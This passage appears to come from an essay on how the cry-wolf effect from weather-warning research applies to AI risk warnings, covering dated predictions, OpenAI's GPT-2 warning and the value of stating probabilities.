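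These results apply only partly to AI. The cry-wolf effect is clearest when the same source gives many warnings, each with a deadline, and people soon learn whether it was right. Most warnings about AI have no deadline and come from many people. An institute that says AI may cause a catastrophe this century cannot be proven wrong next year. This keeps it from losing credibility, but also gives the public less reason to trust it.

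Dated predictions are riskier. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. They argue that a string of failed predictions can weaken trust in the underlying science, though they did not measure trust. AI safety faces the same problem when people forecast AGI or disaster by a particular year, or make claims about a named model, as OpenAI did when it warned about GPT-2.

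Nobody seems to have measured trust in AI safety groups before and after GPT-2. Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment that told some people about that episode and then showed everyone a new warning. Until they do, the weather studies suggest that one or two false alarms do little harm but dozens might do a lot.

LeClerc and Joslyn's result also suggests that people who warn about AI should state the odds, as Hubinger did after Coxon's resignation. If they give a disaster a 10% chance but the public hears only that it is coming, the warning will probably look like a false alarm, even if the estimate was sound.
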